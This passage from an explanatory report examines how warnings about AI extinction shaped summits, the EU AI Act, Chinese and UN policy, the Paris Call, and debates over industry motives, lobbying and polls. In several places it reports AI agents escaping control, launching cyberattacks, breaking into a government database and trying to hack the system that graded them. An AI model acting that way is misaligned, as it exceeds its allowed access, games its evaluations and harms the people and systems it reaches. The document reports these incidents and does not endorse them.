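At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not mention extinction or place any duties on companies. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals had complained beforehand that the summit neglected the workers and communities AI already affected. The American vice president, Kamala Harris, made a similar point in London that week,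 asking whether it is not existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm cancels his health care.

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the promise in the King's Speech that July. By the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill, although more than 100 parliamentarians were asking for one. Ministers reportedly delayed it to stay aligned with the Trump administration. They were under little pressure from voters, since British poll answers on AI and human survival had barely changed between May and November 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus more towards crime and national security. The institute still tests companies' models, but the companies take part voluntarily.

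### The later summits and Bengio's report

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits the companies would set themselves. After that, safety became less prominent, even in the summits' names. France hosted an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025, where Vance dismissed worrying about safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign that summit's declaration, Britain partly because it thought the declaration did not address security enough. India hosted an "AI Impact Summit" a year later.

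The Bletchley summit's most lasting result was probably the *International AI Safety Report*. The governments there asked Bengio to lead a review of the science, and he and his co-writers published an interim version in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated experts to advise the writers.

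Bengio's team had to describe the disagreement over whether loss of control is likely at all, whereas the signatories of the open letter calling for a pause could leave out their critics. The team also had to avoid recommending policies, so its report gave officials a definition of loss of control and a summary of the evidence, which they could use as they chose.

Bengio's public warnings may have helped him get the job, though he would have been a plausible choice without them because he had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and LeCun. LeCun did not get the role despite having the same award, but working for Meta would have counted against him. Bengio had published little on catastrophic risk before 2023, so the officials who chose him presumably knew his views mainly from what he had said in public that year. This is about as close as the record comes to showing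 that media prominence led to an official position.

### The European Union

Von der Leyen quoted a warning about AI to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023 and said that hundreds of AI developers and academics had issued it. She proposed a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the one that assesses climate science. She also promoted the AI Act, which the EU's institutions were then negotiating.

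The final Act includes special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it does if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

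Much of the work on these rules came before the warnings that might seem to have produced them. EU governments had added general-purpose AI to their draft by December 2022, before any of the famous letters. Parliament's committees voted for duties on the developers of large models on 11 May 2023, nearly three weeks before the extinction statement. ChatGPT is enough to explain that vote, because the Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by its use and a chatbot has no single use.

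In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament, including the two leading its work on the AI Act, replied directly to the pause letter. They wrote that they shared some of its concerns but not its more alarmist statements. They said they would write rules for very powerful AI, and asked von der Leyen and President Biden to call a summit. The letter at least strengthened the case for legislation they were already drafting.

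There is better evidence of influence in the Act's wording. One of its recitals, the passages that explain a law without creating duties, calls for attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same phrase is in the Bletchley declaration, which governments signed five weeks before negotiators agreed on the Act. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves. But the legal definition of systemic risk is much broader, covering harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so someone who cared only about discrimination could have supported it.

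Researchers had more say over what the rules mean in practice. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code of practice of July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks, including loss of control. Without any talk of extinction, the EU would probably still have regulated general-purpose models, but it would have been much less likely to include loss of control among those risks.

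### China

Chinese scientists helped write some of the warnings. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the extinction statement and told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, joined Bengio, Hinton and Russell in a statement agreed in Beijing. It proposed "red lines", including a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval.

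Six months later a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that described a future risk of AI acquiring resources, copying itself, seeking power and trying to take control from humans. This description closely resembles the Beijing statement, although the same ideas were circulating widely by then and China had signed the Bletchley declaration. The framework is non-binding guidance. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs an organisation that brings governments and AI experts together, praised its third version for naming loss of control, though the first version had already done so two years earlier. His praise appeared in the Chinese news outlet The Paper, in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) (roughly, "If AI has a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"). The 20 percent in the headline is a guess that Miailhe attributed to two Western researchers, Hinton and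 Bengio.

China's official press covered the subject well before the summer's incidents. In January 2026 a People's Daily commentator interviewed Zeng about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence (Peng and Zeng, 2026, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*). When Anthropic's staff issued warnings that September, the Global Times reported them within two days. Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* translates the report. But according to an opinion column in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Beijing rejected what it saw as "fearmongering" and worried more that people would use AI to tear society apart.

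Two months later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that made a much stronger statement. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

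It is one sentence in a long essay, at the end of a paragraph on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay spends far more space on poor countries' lack of computing power and on unnamed countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. Qing Yuan wants governments to cooperate more, and does not ask anyone to slow down. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Still, *Qiushi*'s website repeated the sentence eleven days later in a shorter version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the journal did not treat it as a mistake.

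The essay names no researcher. The remark about models escaping constraints matches the summer's incidents more closely than it matches anyone's warning, but researchers did make the phrase "intelligence explosion" familiar. Meanwhile, President Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but the Chinese account of their meeting adds little detail.

### The United Nations

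On 12 June 2023 Guterres told reporters that scientists and experts had called AI an existential threat comparable to nuclear war, and that the world must take their warnings seriously. That October he appointed an advisory body, which proposed a scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, and Bengio became the panel's co-chair. The meeting, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first took place in July 2026.

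AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A later UN count, in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), puts the number of leaders at 135. But many of them spoke about fair access to AI or accountability for it, so neither figure measures concern about extinction.

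During that week the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety of increasingly capable AI systems. Altman and Amodei both spoke and asked for international standards or ways to verify what the most advanced systems can do (Xinhua, 2026, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*). Bengio went further in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, calling on governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines and aircraft, and to require liability insurance. He also rejected the companies' claim to be trapped in a race, arguing that their own choices created it.

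The American representative, Michael Kratsios, warned that such discussions must not "drift toward global governance". Bengio was addressing the Security Council, where the United States has a veto, so the council could not have imposed his proposals over American objections.

The summer's incidents again make it hard to say what influenced governments. Bengio began his remarks with AI agents that had escaped and launched cyberattacks. On the day he spoke, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Two days earlier, Albanese and 21 other leaders, including von der Leyen, had issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. They mentioned AI systems gaining unauthorised access before they mentioned the warnings of "leading scientists and executives".

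Guterres made his most specific request on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados. He asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). As in 2023, he urged the world to take the warnings seriously, this time referring to developers who were "themselves sounding the alarm", in the words of allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to develop the framework.

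Governments can be slow to act on researchers' requests. Russell and Walsh asked for a ban on autonomous weapons in their open letter of July 2015. More than ten years later, the day after the summit, Guterres told the Security Council that governments should urgently start negotiating a binding agreement on such weapons, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

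### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, some by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups, including Bengio's organisation LawZero, signed on the first day (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*). Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had signed by the next day. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

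The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text, which lists loss of control among the risks a common testing framework should cover. The table compares this text with what Bengio asked for seven weeks earlier and with the leaders' call from the week of his speech.

| Measure | Bengio's speech | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
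| Independent testing before release | Yes | Yes | "Where appropriate" |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Licences for frontier AI | Yes | No | No |
| Compulsory liability insurance | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | No | No | Yes |
| New international institution | No | Governments should explore it | No |

The signatories see value in sharing information about incidents and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They promise to comply strictly with safety standards, but only those that national authorities have set or recognised, so the promise requires little of a company in a country that has none. They also promise whistleblowers a confidential channel, which laboratory staff had requested in their 2024 letter.

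Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the Call sets no common limit on acceptable risk. It also sets no penalty for breaking a promise. CeSIA, a French safety group, said it lacks effective enforcement. The United States and China, the two countries that dominate AI development, did not sign, although the United States sent its Treasury secretary to the discussion. Google and Meta did not sign either.

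LawZero's signature suggests that Bengio preferred a weak agreement to none. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Macron proposes that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they can sell in a market. This would make the principles binding, but only where governments passed a law to require it.

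## Industry use of the warnings and public suspicion of the messengers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call seven weeks after their chief executives asked the UN Security Council for international standards. Many critics doubt that companies ask for oversight of their own products out of concern for humanity. They suspect warnings of catastrophe make the products sound powerful, lead to rules that burden smaller rivals, or give companies an excuse to race ahead of less careful competitors and China.

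### Critics on both sides of the regulation debate

Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have found a better way to deal with evidence of harm than the cigarette industry did. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to evidence against smoking by asking for more research. AI executives instead talk about future catastrophe, which he argues makes present harms seem small and suggests that only the technology's makers can control it. He doubts that they planned this together and thinks they more likely saw that the idea was useful.

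His evidence is weaker than the comparison. He writes that executives including Musk called for a moratorium in March 2023 and did not observe it, but a campaigning non-profit wrote the pause letter, and Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign it. He also says von der Leyen pushed to water down the AI Act a few months after quoting the extinction statement, but the Commission proposed delaying and simplifying parts of the Act in November 2025, more than two years after her speech.

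Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings protect companies from regulation, but opponents of AI regulation think the warnings bring about the regulation that companies want. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of spreading fear in 2025, said in August 2026 that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the office that issues American driving licences, according to Fortune (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compared Amodei's proposals to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that no cheap generic drug could get through it.

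### Warnings as advertising

The advertising theory is that the warnings promote AI products by implying that an AI capable of killing everyone must also be good enough for office work. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, called this and the other suspicions "clearly false". Alexander, the psychiatrist who tested warnings on his blog's readers in 2016, is not a neutral source because he also co-wrote *AI 2027*.

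His best evidence is the record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky. Amodei did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate on safety rather than race each other. Amodei evidently didn't make up his fears to sell Anthropic's products, but a company can still learn to use a sincere warning as good publicity.

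The content of the recent warnings also fits the theory badly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the agents behind the Hugging Face hack had also tried to break into the system that graded them, and that less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. A bank deciding whether to install AI agents would see this as a reason for caution. Investors might react differently, since they could profit from an extremely powerful technology without using it themselves.

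Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, thinks Amodei means what he writes. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Anthropic went ahead with the sale that November. Altman, whose sincerity Karpf doubts, had said that OpenAI would wait.

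Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, looked to self-deception for an explanation. Ben Goertzel has worked on human-level AI for decades and has his own projects to promote, but his idea is still useful because people more easily believe what suits them. Arguments about whether an executive is sincere may therefore settle less than both sides assume.

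### What companies did when bills arrived

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Altman's request for licences in May 2023 invited suspicion of this, since OpenAI could afford a licensing process that a start-up might not. California's SB 1047 tested whether companies whose leaders had warned of catastrophe would support a law meant to prevent it.

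| Company | Its leader's public warning in 2023 | Position on SB 1047 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the extinction statement | Opposed |
| Google | Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, signed the extinction statement | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the extinction statement | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| xAI | Musk signed the pause letter | Musk said the state should probably pass it |
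| Meta | None | Opposed |

OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Two of its former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it when it was actually proposed. In June 2023 TIME had already published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous", although the licences he had requested two years earlier would have worked in much the same way.

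OpenAI and Google fought SB 1047, which they would not have done if they had been issuing warnings to obtain strict rules. Their opposition fits a simpler suspicion, that they support regulation in general because it earns goodwill and commits them to nothing until someone writes a bill.

The bill was also poorly suited to keeping out small rivals, because it covered only the most expensive models. SB 53 places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a start-up would face them only after becoming a very large company.

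Anthropic is a harder case, because it has supported specific rules. It endorsed SB 53 shortly before the legislature passed it. In June 2026 Amodei proposed compulsory testing for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse him of trying to lock in his company's dominance. Karpf accuses Anthropic of wanting governments to require the practices it already follows. Other companies would then have to change more than Anthropic. Such rules would give Anthropic an advantage over OpenAI and Google rather than over start-ups, but a company that thought its own practices were right would also support them.

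Amodei replied to his critics that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", Fortune reported. The revenue threshold in SB 53 supports him, but his position on open models, which anyone can download and modify, supports the critics more. He has told senators that such models are "going down a very dangerous path". A commentator quoted in the Washington Examiner article paraphrased his position as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition". There is a real safety argument for restricting open models, because developers can't recall them once people have downloaded them, and users can remove their safeguards. But open models are also a cheap alternative to Anthropic's, so a rule against releasing dangerous ones would protect both the public and the company. The proposal alone doesn't show which mattered more to him.

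### Money in elections

Most of the industry's campaign money went to opposing candidates who promise regulation, which suggests that the industry as a whole is not using the warnings to get it. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Super PACs are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favours a single, light set of federal rules over state laws, and the first candidate it targeted was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own groups to oppose state regulation.

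In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson, a former congressman, helps lead both the group and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The two organisations are separate, and Carson had campaigned for AI rules before Anthropic gave the money. Still, readers of his Fortune article about insiders' warnings had good reason to want to know about the donation.

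OpenAI's president and Anthropic were therefore funding opposite sides of the same argument. That is hard to explain if the whole industry was planning to win regulation by frightening people. The groups that wanted safety rules did better in the midterms, although the industry's groups started with far more money.

The industry's groups could still benefit from the alarm. The Cruz–Klobuchar draft would have overridden state AI laws, as Leading the Future had wanted from the beginning. If fear of catastrophe had pushed that bill through Congress, the companies that opposed SB 1047 would have had state laws overridden as part of the bargain. But Cruz had wanted to block state laws long before Coxon resigned, so the idea didn't come from the warnings.

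### The argument for racing

People who make the race argument accept that AI is dangerous. They argue that if someone will build superhuman AI anyway, careful people should build it first, and that they can pay for this only by selling better and better models. Amodei writes that refusing to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Coxon said many of his former colleagues at Anthropic reason similarly about rival companies.

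Warnings about AI helped start the race to build it. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate human-level AI than anyone else, and that he had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but other evidence supports his claim. Goertzel recalls that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* alarmed Musk in 2014, and that Musk then set out to build such an AI himself. Yudkowsky developed many of his arguments on the online forum LessWrong. In a 2024 comment quoted by Freethink, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, wrote that its ideas had clearly influenced leaders at four or more of the five biggest AI companies.

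This is the best-documented case of co-optation, because the record includes what Yudkowsky intended and what the founders did with his ideas. Some of the companies' founders learned to fear superintelligence from campaigners and concluded that they should build it themselves. This is the reverse of Kayser-Bril's account, in which the companies invented the fear and spread it to campaigners.

The argument's weakest point is the assumption that someone else will build it anyway. Each new company makes that more likely, since its rivals have to speed up and can then cite it to make the same argument. The argument also doesn't specify when the leading company should stop. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he saw no way to persuade them otherwise. By September he was proposing that democratic governments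 try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

His September plan still reflects the race, since he promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice companies' commercial advantage or America's lead in AI. Anthropic took only one step alone, letting in outside evaluators who can report on the pace of its work but can't slow it. Karpf doubts that they will stay independent. He points out that bank supervision works because the government requires it. He also points out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs paying around $400,000, and that badly paid evaluators working in its offices may apply for one.

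Amodei had also signed the July letter from AI company staff, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics quickly accused the signatories of regulatory capture, naivety about China and asking Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves. The last criticism is fair when aimed at a chief executive, who can slow his own company, but much less fair when aimed at an ordinary engineer. Even a chief executive can't slow his rivals, so he might ask for government help because he wants everyone to slow down, but he might equally want to keep going until the government acts.

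### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs want to represent paying customers nationwide. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer. As evidence, they cite public replies by Altman, Musk and Hassabis supporting Amodei on the day his essay appeared. They say a slower pace of AI development would reduce the value of a subscription.

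The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, ask for regulation or seek an exemption from antitrust law, but they object to rivals deciding together. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, used the researchers' most extreme warning against executives who had just repeated it, saying that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety.

The lawsuit is hard to reconcile with the advertising theory, because if the calls to slow down were only publicity, the companies made no agreement and subscribers lost nothing. The plaintiffs have to show both that the companies meant what they said and that they had an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself to show one. Publicly endorsing a rival's proposal is somewhat stronger evidence, but the executives did not say how much slower they would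 go. The July letter helps the plaintiffs less, because its signatories were asking the government to act, which American law generally allows even rivals to do together.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work. Senator Hawley, who shares the concern about safety and wants strict testing of advanced AI, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies, because they might collude to stifle competition. The warning that companies can't safely slow down alone thus led some people, including Hawley, to suspect a cartel.

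President Trump raised a different objection. He asked why industry leaders would want regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and called efforts to limit AI part of a conspiracy. His question is a fair one for people who believe in regulatory capture, because companies would not benefit from rules that strict.

### Researchers without a company to promote

The charge that the warnings are advertising doesn't apply to professors who have nothing to sell. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Like earlier surveys, this one is weakened by asking about extinction directly, but company profits can't explain the answers.

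SB 1047 is a clearer test of whether the researchers were serving the industry. Hinton, Bengio and Russell took the opposite side from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which they would probably not have done if they were serving it.

Financial interests can also lead people to play down a danger. LeCun worked for Meta when the company was fighting SB 1047, and Alexander notes that he now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. He has dismissed the warnings for years, so his job probably didn't create his opinion. The same reasoning applies to Amodei, whose fears are older than his company.

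Academics can have other interests, such as research grants, book sales and attention. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, started in 2025 with about $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute. He had made his fears public two years earlier, but his institute now depends partly on people who share them.

Companies can still benefit from an honest academic's warnings. When Altman signed the same one-sentence statement as Hinton, he gained some of Hinton's credibility without promising anything. Alexander shows that the warnings did not begin as a corporate plot, but that doesn't rule out companies having exploited them.

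### Who pays for the warnings

Freethink complains that journalists rarely mention who funds the campaigns. It names Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who later went to prison for fraud, and holds them responsible for hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. The Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. It is therefore no longer a small non-profit, and reporters who quote it should probably say so.

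All three men also invested in Anthropic, so some of the money behind the warnings came from people who stood to profit from AI. But Tallinn had helped to found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute by 2014, seven years before Anthropic was founded. The Institute's proposed ban on superintelligence would also probably make his shares worth much less. The funding helps explain how a minority concern got conferences, films and lobbyists, but it is little evidence either way on whether the concern is justified.

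Safety groups have also been recruiting social media video creators, and the Future of Life Institute runs a programme that funds them. An article excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* describes an effort to spread content about AI's dangers online and suggests that it could cause trouble for the industry's super PACs. In November 2025 an organisation linked to one of those super PACs, Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for national AI rules.

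Paying a creator who already believes a message is different from paying someone to pretend, but viewers usually can't tell the difference. They may also count ten funded videos as ten independent opinions. Clear disclosure in each video would solve most of both problems, whether a safety group or an AI company was paying. Some in the industry make the more serious accusation that the warnings can lead to violence. After someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Lehane's job is to defend OpenAI, and most people who warn of extinction have never encouraged violence.

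Coxon's resignation raised similar questions about who was behind a warning, though he had said he was not working with any outside organisation. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026) reposts a claim by the technology publication Pirate Wires that DEY., a public relations firm that represents prominent AI safety figures, had booked his interviews. One source reportedly said that the firm had also booked Nate Soares for interviews timed to overlap with the announcement. This is weak evidence because the sources are anonymous and the founder of Pirate Wires has worked for a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

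If the claim is true, Coxon misled people about his independence, and some of the attention he received came from professional planning. That would not make his account of the companies false, since several colleagues confirmed it under their own names. Money is an unlikely motive, because he left ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading and, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, two months before his stock options would have vested.

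### What Americans made of the messengers

A poll commissioned by Politico asked about the motives of AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity. About half of respondents said these leaders genuinely believe their warnings, The Express Tribune reported. 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Public First, a London pollster unconnected with the American campaign group of a similar name, surveyed 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.2 points.

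The poll also found that 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. Seventeen percent called this outcome "almost certain", 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. "Terrified" is too strong a word for people who chose "moderate", and without them the total falls to 37 percent, which is not a majority.

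The table shows how the answers differed by vote in the 2024 presidential election.

| Answer | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| AI is good enough, so pause development | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Keep building more advanced AI for its benefits | 31% | 28% | 40% |

Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain. They differed more about the remedy, with Harris voters preferring a pause by 30 points and Trump voters by only 4. A sample of this size probably includes about 650 Trump voters, so their 4-point lead could easily be chance. The wording may have raised support for a pause, because people content with today's chatbots could agree that AI is "good enough" without fearing anything.

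Interviews began five days after Coxon resigned and the day after Amodei published his essay, and Trump called the danger a hoax while interviewing was under way. The poll therefore measured opinion at a moment of unusual alarm. No earlier poll asked the same questions, so the results can't show whether the executives' calls to slow down had made people more or less suspicious.

People who think the leaders are sincere do not necessarily trust them. Later that month, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in AI company leaders. If both polls are roughly right, at least a quarter of Americans don't trust these leaders but do believe that they honestly fear their own products. Karpf has a similar view of Amodei.

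Public First asked about "AI leaders", which could mean Altman, Hinton or both. To find out whether people distrust a warning because the speaker stands to profit, a pollster would have to ask the same question separately about executives, employees who resign and university professors.
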